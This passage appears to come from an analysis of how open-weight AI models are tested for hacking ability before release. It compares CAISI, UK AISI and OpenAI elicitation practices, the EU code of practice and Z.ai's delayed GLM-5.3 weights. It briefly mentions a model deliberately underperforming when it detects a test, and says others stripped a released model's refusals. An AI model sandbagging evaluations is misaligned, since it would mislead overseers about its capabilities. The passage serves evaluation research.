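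The evaluator also has to work out what the release would add to the models attackers can already download. Suppose the best existing open-weight model, with the same scaffold and fine-tuning, solves 61 percent of the puzzles and completes five range runs. The new model would add 7 percentage points and two range runs, and the difference in range runs could easily be chance. If the evaluator had tested the older model only in a plain agent, it might have scored 45 percent and completed no range runs. The new model would then have seemed to add 23 points and a new ability to complete range runs. The comparison is fair only if the evaluator puts the same effort into both models, which roughly doubles the work.

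### What evaluators do now

None of the main published assessments follows the whole design.

| | CAISI on GLM-5.2 | AISI on GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | OpenAI on gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | Left in place | Repeated refused tasks | Removed |
| Agent | Simple loop | No special elicitation | Basic terminal and browser tools |
| Limits | 1 million weighted tokens per puzzle, 300 messages per exploit | Five attempts per puzzle, ten range runs | 12 attempts per puzzle |
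| Fine-tuning | None reported | None reported | Reinforcement learning |
| Ranges | No | Yes | Yes |

CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and could have tested a version without refusals, but didn't. Removing refusals would probably have made little difference to the exploit-writing scores, since the model never refused those tasks. The simple loop and limited budgets could matter more. CAISI's token limit is also hard to compare with others because it weights tokens by type. Output counts in full, new input counts at 23 percent, and all input, including text the model rereads, counts at a further 2 percent. An agent that wrote 300,000 tokens and took in 20 million, of which one million were new, would use 930,000 of the one million weighted tokens allowed.

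AISI's view that its results are only slightly too low may be right for puzzles with generous token limits. This is less certain for the ranges, where a scaffold with better memory might have helped GLM-5.2 get past the step where it stalled.

OpenAI came closest to a worst case, but it used a simple scaffold and gave rival open-weight models no malicious fine-tuning. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that the lack of fine-tuning underestimates what the rivals could do. This makes gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison, so it doesn't undermine their conclusion that gpt-oss added little risk in biology. In the hacking tests, however, they compared gpt-oss only with OpenAI's closed o3, so those tests don't show how much gpt-oss added to what attackers could already do with open-weight models.

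METR's review of OpenAI's gpt-oss assessment shows how a deadline can limit such work. OpenAI considered only suggestions that it could carry out within 14 business days. METR made 17 suggestions, and OpenAI counts nine as adopted. By METR's own tally, OpenAI adopted five of the seven on elicitation but only two of the six on additional tests. OpenAI did save time by trying its method on an existing model, o4-mini, and sharing the early results with reviewers before it ran the experiments on gpt-oss.

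Evaluators who lack the weights have fewer options. UK AISI and CAISI published their Kimi K3 results on 23 July, four days before the planned release of the weights. They ran only a selection of their hacking tests because of how the model was hosted. An assessment at that stage can still influence the release, but evaluators need the weights or the developer's help to test a fine-tuned version.

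### What rules and frameworks require

The EU code already calls for much of this design. Developers who sign it commit to elicitation that is at least state of the art and at least matches the abilities of the people likely to misuse the model. The code suggests varying the computing power, scaffold and tools, and fine-tuning the model. It also covers deliberate underperformance by a model that detects a test.

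Evaluation teams should get access to the model version with the fewest safeguards, enough computing power for long and repeated runs, and engineers who can fix bugs or refusals that artificially lower scores. The code gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate period for most evaluations. It doesn't specify a number of attempts, a scaffold or a fine-tuning budget, so two developers could run very different tests and both claim to comply.

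A developer can skip outside evaluation if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already met the code's conditions. One condition is that the new model scores no higher on relevant "light-weight benchmarks". If those were chat tests, they could miss a large improvement in the model's abilities as an agent. The code partly guards against this by also requiring that the models have no known difference in abilities that would materially raise the risk.

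Developers don't have to follow the EU AI Act's Code of Practice if they show in other ways that they comply with the Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and enforcement is due to start a year later. The European Commission has the power to recall a model, but a recall can't retrieve copies people have already downloaded. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the code's section on elicitation with what eight developers, including Z.ai and DeepSeek, report. The practices it records include flexible token limits in hacking tests.

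Some developers have their own frameworks. OpenAI's sets a "High" threshold for abilities that significantly increase existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI assessed both the original gpt-oss and its fine-tuned versions against that threshold. METR objected that OpenAI had not published clear criteria for reaching it. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but it did not share them, so outsiders can't check how close gpt-oss came.

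The framework by Tse and colleagues requires developers to test a maliciously fine-tuned version of a model before release. It allows a full release only if the risk is broadly acceptable for altered versions too, including uncensored ones. In the worked example, a full release would therefore depend on the last row of the table. The framework also recommends lower danger thresholds for open-weight models than for closed ones, since the developer can't add protections later, but it gives no numerical thresholds for hacking.

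### Z.ai's delay of GLM-5.3

When Z.ai introduced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, it announced that it would delay releasing the weights by two weeks. According to eWeek, Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, which wrote the framework with Z.ai, said this was the first time he knew of that a Chinese lab had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying weights.

*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts these temporary restrictions with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting flaws. Axios reports that Z.ai acknowledged it couldn't keep such a rule in place once the weights were public.

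The announced two-week delay contains ten business days, half the period the EU code suggests. Z.ai may have started testing earlier, so the delay doesn't show how long the whole assessment took. The model card reports high hacking scores but no results from safety tests or from a maliciously fine-tuned version. Z.ai co-wrote the framework that calls such tests necessary, but the framework came out in November, after the model's release.

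Z.ai's two-week delay in releasing GLM-5.3's weights gave its partners a head start in finding and fixing flaws. The delay could do less to make the public weights safe, because others later removed the model's refusals. A worst-case test during the delay would have been useful only if Z.ai had been willing to extend it or cancel the release after a bad result.

### Objections

A model can pass a worst-case test that fixes the attacker, budget and threshold. Without those limits, an evaluator can always imagine a richer attacker, a better scaffold or another thousand attempts, which is a good argument against open-ended tests. OpenAI's assessment of gpt-oss had a defined attacker, and the company released gpt-oss partly because of the results. The conclusion of a limited test applies only to attackers within its limits, and the evaluator should say so.

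A model can also pass by comparison with existing ones, since a release that adds nothing new may do little harm. But Wallace and colleagues warn, and Tse and colleagues agree, that a series of small increases in capability could eventually reach a dangerous level. Evaluators therefore need an absolute limit as well as a comparison.

Another objection is that benchmarks exaggerate the danger because they lack active defenders. UK AISI and CAISI add that The Last Ones contains a planted route to the goal, which a real network might not have. A completed run therefore doesn't prove that an agent could break into a well-defended company. A failure is more informative, since an agent that can't complete an undefended range, even after serious efforts to elicit its capabilities, is unlikely to do better against defenders.

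The objection matters less for attacks that defenders can't see, such as GLM-5.3's work on Firefox. For network attacks, evaluators could test an agent on the same range with and without monitoring and account lockouts. This would cost more, but it would show how much of the agent's success depends on nobody responding.

A third objection is that new scaffolds will soon make any result out of date. This objection is the hardest to answer, because the weights stay public while the programs around them improve. On InterCode, for example, a better agent loop nearly doubled GPT-4o's score.

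Tse and colleagues recommend new tests whenever a model's training, tools or agent abilities change materially. After a release, evaluators can use such tests to warn defenders and inform decisions about the next model, but the release can't be undone. They therefore have to leave a margin before release. If an agent scores 58 percent with the best scaffold and the limit is 60, a modest improvement in scaffolding would put it over the limit, so the developer should treat that result as a fail. Nobody knows how large the margin should be, but evaluators could estimate it by running older models in newer scaffolds and measuring how much their scores rise.
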